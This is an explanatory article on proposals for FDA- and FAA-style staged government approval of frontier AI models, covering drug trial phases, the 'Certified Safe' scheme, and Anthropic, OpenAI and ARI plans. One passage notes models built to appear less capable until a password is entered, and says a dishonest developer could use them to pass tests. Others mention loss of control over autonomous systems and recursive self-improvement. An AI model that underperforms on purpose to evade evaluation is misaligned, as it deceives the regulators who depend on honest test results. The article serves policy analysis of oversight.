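# FDA-style staged approval for frontier AI models

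## Drug approval phases and their proposed counterparts for AI models

Staged approval is a proposed form of regulation in which the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, would need government permission at several points between planning the model and releasing it to the public. Proposals are usually based on how the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI at a congressional hearing in 2023, and others have suggested licenses for developing models, deploying them or running large data centers. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) criticize most of this debate for relying on "vague metaphors". The drug system has specific stages and rules about who must prove what, and only some of them carry over to AI.

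### One drug's path through the FDA

A company that hopes a compound will treat a kidney disease first tests it in the laboratory and in animals to learn whether it could cause serious harm. These studies are usually small, according to FDA's *Step 2*, but they must provide detailed information on doses and toxicity. A rule that FDA (2026) issued in September replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in the agency's regulations. The change clarifies that companies may also use human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models where these suit the question, but it does not alter the standard of evidence.

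Next the company files an investigational new drug application, which contains the toxicity data, manufacturing information and the plan for trials in people. FDA reviewers have 30 days to examine it, as FDA's *Step 3* explains. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, the trial may begin after those 30 days unless the agency forbids it. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) notes that an institutional review board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists at a hospital or research institution, must also review the plan. FDA can halt a trial at any later time with an order called a clinical hold, for example if participants face an unreasonable risk, though holds are rare.

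Trials in people then run through three phases, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* sets out:

- **Phase I** generally takes 20 to 80 people, either patients or healthy volunteers. Researchers want to know how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises.
- **Phase II** takes no more than several hundred patients. It asks whether the drug works against the particular disease and what its common short-term side effects are.
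- **Phase III** usually takes several hundred to several thousand patients. It gathers the further evidence that FDA needs to weigh benefit against risk, and that doctors need on the label.

A Phase III trial lasts one to four years. The FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase I, 33 percent from Phase II and 25 to 30 percent from Phase III. At those rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I get through all three phases. Trials of these sizes catch common side effects far more reliably than rare ones.

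The phases are stages of research, and the law does not require a separate approval to move from one to the next. They may overlap, and one application can cover several. The company has to tell FDA about new study plans and serious side effects, and FDA can respond with a hold. A scheme that required approval for an AI model at every stage would therefore require more approvals than drug law does.

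To sell the drug, the company files a new drug application, which must contain every study, from the first animal data to Phase III, along with the proposed label. FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the file for review and then, according to FDA's *Step 4*, 6 to 10 months to reach a decision. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each review their own part. FDA relies on the company's data rather than running its own trials, so its inspectors visit trial sites and compare the reported results with medical records. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a letter that lists the problems.

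For decades, the FDA expected two rigorous trials before approving a drug. In February 2026, its leaders announced that one trial would become the default, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). The change was smaller than it sounds because many recent drugs had already reached the market on a single pivotal study after Congress amended the law in 1997, as BioPharma Dive pointed out.

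Phase IV begins after approval. FDA can require further studies, often with several thousand patients, and it collects reports of adverse events from doctors and companies. This post-market surveillance is needed because review before sale cannot catch every problem. When a new risk is found, FDA usually adds a warning to the label, though in rare cases the drug leaves the market.

### Who has to prove what

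A company seeking to market a drug bears the burden of proof. Under the U.S. Code, FDA must refuse the drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if the agency has too little information to tell. FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

The company's burden is lighter before human trials. It must supply adequate safety information, but the trial can then go ahead unless the agency finds a reason to stop it. The government carries more of the burden when it withdraws a drug already on sale, because it must make a finding based on new evidence and normally must offer the company a hearing first. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval immediately. "FDA-style" therefore does not specify who would carry the burden at each stage of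 AI approval. A rule that lets a developer proceed unless the regulator objects within 30 days would follow drug law as closely as one that makes the developer wait for approval.

### How FDA got its veto

Congress built this system in stages, spurred by two disasters. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without permission, and the government had to prove the label false before it could remove the product from the market. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments. Meadows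 puts the deaths at 107, many of them children.

No law required a toxicity test. FDA could seize the stock only on the technicality that "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. Nearly all of FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, but it let a drug go on sale if FDA did not object within 60 days. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors abroad widely prescribed for morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* describes how Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, judged the company's data incomplete and refused to approve the drug, despite growing pressure from the company. In 1961, reports began to connect thalidomide with severe birth defects, which affected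 thousands of children in Europe.

Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but drug makers at the time routinely sent doctors new medicines to try on patients. By 1962, about 20,000 people in the United States had taken thalidomide in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required manufacturers to prove, with evidence from well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected, and the agency had 180 days to evaluate an application. The amendments also made the government responsible for writing rules for drug trials, including a requirement that patients give informed consent.

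### What approval regulation is

Carpenter and Ezell call the core of this system approval regulation. They define it as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. A scheme must include both mandatory testing and a veto to meet this definition.

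Registration gives a government information about who is building what, but builders don't need permission to continue. Disclosure rules require more information but still give the government no veto. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but no permission depended on the results. A plain entry barrier, such as a high fee or a quota, can keep a firm out of a market without anyone running an experiment. Carpenter and Ezell also distinguish approval regulation from the European Union's AI Act, which requires an assessment before deployment of whether a high-risk system meets set standards.

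The combination leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, because a regulator's bar for release is probably higher than their own, and to follow the methods the regulator prescribes. Most of the cost therefore comes from the experiments rather than the official decision. A drug company also expects to submit more drugs later, which gives it a reason to maintain a good reputation with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets all the conditions this arrangement depends on.

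### The life of a frontier model

Engineers plan a frontier model's training by choosing the data, the design of the network and the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. During the training run, thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over weeks or months. For most of the run, the model is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can test during the run.

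Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long problems, operate software and refuse some requests. Internal use often begins around this time, with the developer's own staff and systems using the model for tasks such as writing code. In a limited release, a restricted and usually vetted group of outsiders gets access. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. Some developers instead publish the model's learned parameters (open weights), which lets anyone copy, run and modify it. Internal use can overlap with further training, and a developer may skip the limited release.

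*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, places official checks along this path, although it borrows mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need a training authorization. To get one, it would describe the model, the timetable, the expected growth in the model's abilities, and the safety and security measures agreed with the regulator. While the regulator monitored the run, the two sides would draw up requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model met them all, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions for lawful deployment and the developer's continuing duties.

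Matched by purpose, the two sequences line up only in part.

| Drug | Frontier model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and making a compound | Training plan | Poorly. FDA's first gate comes later, so a training authorization has no drug counterpart. |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Training run and further training, with tests of checkpoints and of the finished model | In part. Both look for danger early, but the model is still changing during the tests. |
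| Compound in storage | Trained model before any release | No counterpart. The compound does nothing on the shelf; the model can act as soon as someone runs it. |
| Investigational application, with 30 days for FDA to object | Permission for internal use or limited release | Close in form, if a regulator had such a power. |
| Phase I, 20 to 80 people | Internal use | Loosely. Staff use the model to get work done as well as to study it, and there is no dose to raise step by step. |
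| Phase II, up to several hundred patients | Early limited release | In part. The group is small and under watch, but there is no single disease to treat. |
| Phase III, several hundred to several thousand patients | Wider limited release | In part. The group is larger, but usually without a comparison group. |
| New drug application | Application for general release | Close. A regulator judges a file of evidence and answers yes or no. |
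| Phase IV and adverse event reports | Monitoring after general release | Close for a model on the developer's own servers, poor for open weights. |

The storage row matters most for deciding where to put the gates. A drug candidate endangers patients from the first dose, and the law puts its first gate just before that dose. A trained model can write and run software on the developer's machines before any outsider has access to it. A gate only at release would miss that period, much as the 1938 Act missed the thalidomide that American patients took before any sale. *Certified Safe* would in principle cover the period by forbidding unapproved internal deployment, but it lists such deployment among the main enforcement problems.

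Phases II and III are also hard to adapt to AI because they test whether a drug works for a stated disease, and a general-purpose model has no such defined use. The FDA can accept a serious side effect when a known group of patients is likely to benefit enough. For a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to add up benefits across an open-ended list of uses or judge the danger alone. Marcus asked for a regime that balances risks and benefits, whereas *Certified Safe* centers approval on a demonstration of safety.

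Approval also applies to one fixed drug, and a company may not amend its application to substitute a different one. A developer can change what a model can do after approval by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. A model can also be harder to recall than a drug. In 1937 inspectors followed order slips from the factory to the drugstore and recovered nearly all of the elixir. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot collect the copies once it has published the weights.

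## The case for government approval at every stage

Some steps in developing and releasing an AI model, such as publishing its weights, are hard to undo. Supporters of staged approval therefore argue that a government agency should review test results before such a step and be able to block it. The idea predates today's chatbots, and early versions required approval at fewer stages.

### From algorithms to frontier models

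Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that criminal law and lawsuits would not be enough to deal with the harm that complex algorithms could do. Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and they have to decide who was at fault even when the programmers cannot explain what the algorithm did. Tutt proposed a specialist federal agency that could review the most dangerous algorithms before they reached the market.

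Gary Marcus brought a similar proposal to the Senate in May 2023. He wanted a safety review before widespread deployment and an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. According to *Certified Safe*, other testimony that year included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing scheme, and a call for licensing with security guarantees from Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then published a framework that would make a license depend on testing before deployment, risk management and the reporting of harmful incidents. Not all of these plans are approval regulation, since a company can hold a license without any official having judged the particular model it wants to release.

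*Safe Before Sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, draws lessons for foundation models from the FDA's oversight of drugs and medical devices. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The paper places the main approval decision at entry to the market, but it also stresses the FDA's accompanying powers. Inspectors can examine a company's data, processes and systems at will, companies must report failures and harm to a central registry, and every approved medical device carries a unique identifier. The FDA also reviews new safety and efficacy data on approved drugs every 6 to 12 months.

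Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, supported FDA-style approval for AI on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on October 6, 2026. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars. Hinton thought that AI companies should face at least that much, and should have to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before they release it.

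Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, raised the question of what it would take to get approval, and Hinton's reported answer is general. A longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), describes the standard as ample evidence from the developer plus an independent evaluation, though it mixes the journalist's interpretation with Hinton's own words. Hinton doesn't name a test, an acceptable level of risk or an agency in either account. He came across the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, which left him slightly more optimistic about Congress, although he noted that the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI.

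Hinton does not want to stop AI development. He compares regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake, because AI is too useful and profitable for everyone to give up. But one of his remarks supports requiring approval at more stages than the one he asked for. When the host asked whether a model a company had decided not to release might escape, he replied, according to 虎嗅网, that a model file does nothing by itself and that the danger begins when the company runs it to test it.

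### One model's path to approval

*Certified Safe* also includes approval gates before release. It gives approval power to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, which it places in the Department of Energy to make the example concrete. Suppose a company wants to train a language model called Heron and offer it to the public through a website and to other businesses through an API.

**Planning.** The company first reports how much computation it plans to use. If the figure is below 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the regulator would normally take no further action. Heron is to use three times that amount, so it enters the process. The regulator cannot refuse anything yet, but it can require a project slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design, to enter the process too. The company has a reason to talk to officials early, because it will later have to show that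 its model is safe.

**Training authorization.** A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials handles the case. The company sends the board a full specification of the model and its data, a training timetable, and a description of the safety measures it will use during training. The company must also show that its data centers are secure enough for a model of the expected ability, because anyone who steals the finished weights gets the model without paying to train it.

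The board examines the forecasts in the application most closely. The company must predict how Heron will score on specified tests at several checkpoints during training, give a tolerance range for each prediction, and defend the predictions with evidence. If officials cannot confirm that the reasoning is sound, they are unlikely to authorize the run. They can also refuse if the safety measures or security fall short. The forecasts determine how strict those measures have to be, so a company that overestimates Heron's ability pays for protection it does not need, while one that underestimates it risks a pause later.

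**Monitored training.** At each checkpoint, the company tests Heron and compares the scores with its forecasts. If Heron scores well above the forecast range at the second checkpoint, for example, the company must revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts point to a much more capable model, the company must also strengthen security and safety measures. The board can stop the run in an extreme case, such as when Heron already matches the best existing models a third of the way through training and is still expected to improve substantially. It can also stop a run it would not have authorized had it known the updated forecasts.

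Meanwhile the two sides agree on the requirements Heron must meet before release. The regulator takes the lead on the list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the company takes the lead on a plan of experiments to test each one. The requirements can be as exact as those in aviation, where a two-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds special conditions when the general rules do not cover a new design, and it wrote 32 of them for the Airbus A380.

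Heron's list might include a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test for social bias. If the checkpoints show that Heron will be able to browse the web without help, the regulator could also require it to respect robots.txt files, which state the pages automated visitors may open. Every item needs a test that compliant models reliably pass and others reliably fail. Agreement on the list matters because it commits the regulator to the view that a model which meets every item is ready for the deployment described. The next phase cannot start until the regulator has verified the list, the plan and the final version of the model.

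**Tests and findings.** The company now runs the experiments. Testers must try to bring out Heron's full ability using any method its future users will have, including further training if outsiders will be able to do that. The company then submits the results, with an argument for each requirement that no single test can settle.

Officials have complete access to the model, including its weights. They repeat a sample of the experiments without telling the company which ones, and they can add their own tests. If they cannot confirm that Heron meets a requirement, they can ask for more evidence or find that the model fails. After a failure, the company can either retrain the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask to release the same model in a narrower setting where the requirement does not apply.

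Once Heron has met every requirement, the board considers the results together. If it is satisfied, it issues a deployment card that states where and how the company may deploy the model. Every other use is illegal, so a card for the website and the programming interface would not permit the company to publish the weights. The card can also require outside monitoring, a shutdown procedure or specific security measures at the sites that run the model.

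**After release**, the company and the regulator keep testing Heron with the newest techniques, since better software around a model can make it more capable than it was at approval. The company reports harmful incidents and near misses, and tells the regulator when it plans to retrain the model to fix a problem. Small fixes don't have to interrupt the service. Inspectors visit the company, and the regulator can fine it, or suspend or revoke the certification. The company does not have to renew its approval on a fixed schedule.

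### Why the design follows aircraft certification

Most of this procedure comes from how the FAA certifies a new type of airplane. The certification basis, the test plan, the board and the special conditions all have direct counterparts there. *Certified Safe* argues that the FAA's process is a suitable model because AI and airplane projects follow a similar course. In both, engineers settle a design, spend heavily for some months on something they can test, and put it into service only after testing it.

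Aircraft certification also avoids the problem that a general-purpose AI model, unlike a drug, has no single intended use. The FAA mainly checks whether an airplane meets a list of safety conditions for its category. An AI regulator could do the same for a category of deployment, such as use by a company's own staff or public release, without first assessing the model's total benefits.

Supporters can point to the impressive safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than 10 million flights a year. Certification shares the credit for that record with pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. The figure also leaves out the 346 people who died in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, because both planes belonged to foreign airlines. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to exempt the plane from one requirement and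 had concealed what it knew about an unsafe system. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. The case shows that detailed requirements protect people only if the regulator can find out when a company is misleading it.

### What a veto adds

A company would test its AI models even without a regulator, if only to avoid embarrassment. In a 2007 mathematical model, Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting explain why a regulator's veto should make it test more. In their model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can pay for experiments that the regulator can see, and then decide whether to submit the product. The regulator can only approve or reject what it receives.

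Requiring a regulator's approval can make a company test a model more than it otherwise would. Suppose the company and the regulator both start out thinking that a model has a 50 percent chance of meeting some requirement. A model that meets it always passes the relevant test, while one that does not still passes half the time. The probability that the model meets the requirement is 80 percent after two passes, about 94 percent after four, and about 97 percent after five. A company satisfied with 80 percent would stop after two tests if the decision were its own, but would have to run five if the regulator insisted on 95 percent.

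The veto also gives a company that privately suspects a serious flaw reason to fix the product or give it up before the regulator sees it, because the company can expect further tests to expose the flaw. These results depend on tests that can distinguish good products from bad ones. In the example, each test has an independent chance of catching a bad model. The regulator would learn little more from five tests that all miss the same flaw than from one.

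Supporters have good reason to think that AI companies would set their own safety standards too low. The rewards of being first go to the company, whereas a large accident would mostly hurt people who neither built the model nor used it. Competition also pushes companies to rush. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to hurry through testing to meet a launch date. A regulator with a veto would remove much of the benefit of rushing, because submitting too little safety evidence could delay the release.

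*Certified Safe* predicts that needing future approvals will restrain AI companies more than it restrains aircraft makers. Rivals overtake a leading model within about a year, so a developer that angered the regulator could quickly fall behind while waiting for its next approval. Boeing depends less on a steady flow of new designs, which may help explain why it took the risk with the 737 MAX.

### Knowledge that the market would not pay for

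A second argument is that required tests give society information that companies might otherwise never gather. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute, Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West treat the production of information as one of the FDA's main achievements, alongside the safety of individual drugs. The FDA can demand evidence from drug companies because it controls entry to the market, which gives it what they call "a big stick".

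Good tests for dangerous abilities are expensive to develop, and the company that pays for one gets only part of the benefit. If it finds a reliable way to measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, its competitors can use the method too. A finding that its own model is dangerous may also cost it sales. Each developer therefore has reason to spend less on this research than would be best for everyone. Requiring a test changes that incentive, because a company cannot sell its model until someone has found a way to carry out the test.

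A regulator can also gather the knowledge in one place. The FAA publishes guidance on how to show compliance with common requirements, so each manufacturer does not have to work out its own method. *Certified Safe* proposes the same for AI, together with a shared database of incidents and a private collection of tests that developers could not prepare for. Over several approvals, the regulator would learn which forecasts had been accurate and which tests had missed problems. Voluntary testing could produce some of this knowledge, but a company could keep unfavorable results to itself.

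Much of this benefit depends on the regulator publishing test results. It must protect trade secrets and any result that would help someone build a weapon, and the design lets companies mark parts of their applications as proprietary. If the regulator kept most results confidential, it would learn a great deal, but outside researchers and competing developers would learn much less.

### Who should have to prove safety

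A developer knows what data it used, how the model behaved during training and which tests gave worrying results. Without an approval requirement, the public or a government agency has to discover a danger from outside and then prove it. Supporters want the developer to bear that burden because it has the information. 虎嗅网 compares Hinton's version of this argument to the principle in sport that nobody should be both player and referee.

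Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how hard the task can be for outsiders. The company installed software in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. When regulators noticed a discrepancy, Volkswagen gave them false and incomplete technical explanations. In 2015, an employee ignored instructions and told regulators about the software. If Volkswagen had been required to resolve regulators' doubts before selling new cars, its unsatisfactory answers could have kept those cars off the market.

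The Volkswagen case also supports measures beyond shifting the burden of proof, because the company cheated on official tests that its cars had to pass. This is why the proposed AI regulator would get full access to the model and repeat tests in secret, and why *Certified Safe* asks for protection and rewards for employees who report violations.

Supporters also argue that a strong government power to recall models after release would in practice become a power over release. A company that knows the regulator can order a product off the market will want the regulator's view before launch, but it would have no agreed list of requirements or timetable. Formal approval would at least tell the company what it has to show. Anthropic's proposal for outside testers, with a government power to block a release, puts fewer steps under official control than staged approval would.

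### How many models would need review

Officials could not feasibly examine every AI product, but a frontier AI regulator would have far fewer products to oversee than the FDA. In 2024, the proposed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations excluded every existing model, and only a few companies could afford to cross it. The FDA oversees about 20,000 prescription drugs, along with thousands of devices and animal drugs, and in 2024 it had $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products. The AI regulator could also charge applicants fees, as the FDA does.

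A compute threshold would limit the number of models the agency has to review, but each review would take a great deal of expert work, and the agency and the companies would be recruiting from the same small group of specialists. The threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Gopher, the best language model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a standard test of knowledge. The same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, so dangerous models may eventually fall below the threshold. Lowering it would bring in more companies and more harmless models, so measured capability may be a better trigger for review.

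### What supporters concede

*Certified Safe* grades 12 practical difficulties by how much they threaten the scheme. It considers three manageable, four uncertain and five "deep", meaning that approval regulation will not succeed without much more work on them. Secret training runs are among the manageable difficulties because they need large data centers that are hard to hide. The weakening of the computation threshold is one of the deep difficulties.

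Another weakness is unauthorized deployment. Once Heron's supervised training ended, its developer could copy the model and secretly let its own engineers use it. The developer could also get approval for one version and deploy another. Researchers have built models that appear less capable until someone enters a password, and a dishonest developer could use such a model to pass the tests. Hardware checks and whistleblowers would help, but no established method rules these tricks out. This weakness is serious because the scheme's advantage over a single gate at release is that it covers the earlier stages.

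The list of requirements would also be hard to get right. Aviation regulators wrote their rules over decades, adding to them after each crash. An AI regulator would have to list dangers that nobody has yet seen, and it might assume that the worst possible accident resembles the worst one so far. Even a list without obvious gaps could fail if two minor weaknesses combined to cause a major one. For many of the items, developers do not yet have tests that could show compliance with confidence.

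The FAA can limit expected casualties from the hazards of a commercial space launch to 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. Supporters reply that a regulator could still require a developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as long as the remaining risk is not clearly unacceptable. That may be workable, but officials would have to use judgment where an aircraft inspector could often rely on a measurement, and a refusal would be easier to dispute.

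The last serious difficulty is delay, particularly because slow approvals could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. To save time, the requirements would be drawn up during training and results reviewed as they arrive. The design also allows for requiring approval only before release at first, then adding approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves.

The tests that staged approval depends on may not be ready in time. *Certified Safe* recommends urgent work on testing methods, conditions for deployment and ways to track computation so that approval can be effective in the future. In October 2026, Hinton guessed that only a year or two remained before the situation became much worse, IT之家 reported. If he is right, a government that waited for reliable tests could act too late, and one that acted now would have to approve or refuse models on evidence that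 the scheme's supporters consider inadequate. A regulator that took the burden of proof seriously would then often have to refuse approval, even for models that were in fact safe.

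## The case for outside testing with a power to block release

Under a narrower proposal than staged approval, outside experts would test the most capable models for a few catastrophic risks, and the government could stop or reverse a release. Developers would not need permission to start a training run or to use a new model internally. This is still approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense.

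Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published the fullest version of this proposal in June 2026 and extended it in November to cover training. OpenAI published a competing plan in June, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published another in August.

### Anthropic's June proposal

Anthropic used to favor disclosure laws over binding safety rules. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become able to help people make biological weapons, but could not yet tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers describe their safety practices. Then its model Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.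 Amodei concluded that the risks had arrived and that disclosure was no longer enough.

Anthropic published a detailed Advanced AI Framework with the essay. According to the company's summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in *Certified Safe*, so more models would cross it, but the financial test exempts small companies.

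The rules address four risks. A model could help people develop biological weapons or attack the computer systems of hospitals and the energy grid. Developers could also lose control of a system that acts on its own. The fourth risk, automated research and development, is on the list because AI that speeds up AI research could make the other three worse.

A covered developer would test its own model for these risks and publish a summary of the results, along with regular reports on the risks across the company. At least one qualified independent evaluator would then review the tests and reports and publish its findings. If the outside assessment pointed to an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release, or reverse it if the model was already in use. Companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties based on their global annual revenue, with higher penalties for repeated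 violations. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Amodei describes the grounds for blocking a model in two ways, and a law would have to choose between them. In one passage, he would block any model that does not meet "high standards of safety", so the developer would have to show that its model passes. In his list of proposals, the government would block a model after determining that it presents unacceptable risks. Under that wording, officials would need evidence of danger, and a developer could release a model that nobody knew how to evaluate properly.

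An administration could abuse its power to block releases by punishing a company or favoring its rival. Amodei would restrict the power to the four listed risks, so that officials could not block a model over political opinions in its output. He would also add protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Outside assessment would make abuse harder too, because officials would struggle to defend a refusal that contradicted published test results. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models become more capable and more evaluators become available.

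### Why Amodei chose aviation

Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. He chose the FAA as his template because he wants AI models, like airplanes, to go through technical testing and auditing before they enter service.

Amodei doesn't explain why he prefers the FAA to the FDA, but another part of his essay suggests a reason. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that a candidate may well be useless or unsafe. He worries that this process will delay the many new drugs he expects AI to produce. A frontier model held up for that long would be obsolete before its release.

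*Certified Safe* also starts from aircraft certification but ends up with a gate before training, so the FAA comparison does not by itself lead to a single gate. Amodei is cautious because he fears writing rules too early. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to control. He had seen the problem in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. With a rigid list of requirements, he writes, a company could easily spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy.

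Amodei did not expect the comparison with airplanes to hold forever. He wrote that governments may need more aggressive measures if AI systems come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

### The November extension

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extends the plan to the period before release. Amodei's main new concern is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Current models cannot build their successors without human help, but he thinks they may be able to soon. Recursive self-improvement could happen entirely inside a company, where a veto over releases would have no effect. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he now wants companies to slow down.

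Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would cover the company's monitoring and security, and the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended. Government agencies or private organizations they license would test the model.

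Outside evaluators would also work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, to check whether the company's safety practices operate as described. Bank regulators already place examiners on site in this way, as Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs employee, points out in the newsletter post *AI* (2026).

The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei wants such decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary or secretive judgments. He also proposes that an agency stop models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh says this combination is close to a license to train. The arrangement still differs from staged approval because a company could continue unless officials objected.

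Amodei would also require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Such a law would have to state when the wait begins and what the developer may do in the meantime. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. This would make it harder to test one version and use another. Until the wait ends, the developer could use the fingerprinted version only for safety testing. It could keep training the model, because a ban on further training would give developers a reason to set aside fewer versions for testing.

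Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The delays are modest partly because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would rather pause AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He expects decisions to block a model to involve disputed judgments, given how little anyone can measure. He still supports the power to block releases because he does not trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

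### Two competing plans

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for mandatory testing before release, whereas a White House executive order of the same month relied on voluntary review. Once it had enough experts and equipment, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

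Suppose CAISI found that a new model could guide an inexperienced person through making a pathogen. Anthropic's plan would let the government stop the release. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release the model anyway, but the public would learn about the finding and the developer's response. It would give developers other reasons to be careful by keeping them liable for severe harm and prohibiting federal agencies from using unevaluated models on government systems.

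OpenAI's deadline would protect developers from an agency that delays a release by doing nothing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the deadline would also limit the required evaluation to what CAISI's budget allows. If several companies released models in the same month, an understaffed CAISI might finish none of the evaluations in time.

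ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* starts from safety standards rather than a decision about each release. The standards would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and a regulator would set the minimum standard for it. The framework would have to address Anthropic's four risks, plus harmful manipulation and chemical and nuclear threats. The regulator would review the standards periodically but could not reduce the margin of safety.

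Government examiners would check whether each company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, including during internal use. The framework would have to state when the company must stop development or deployment. If the examiners and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled the dispute.

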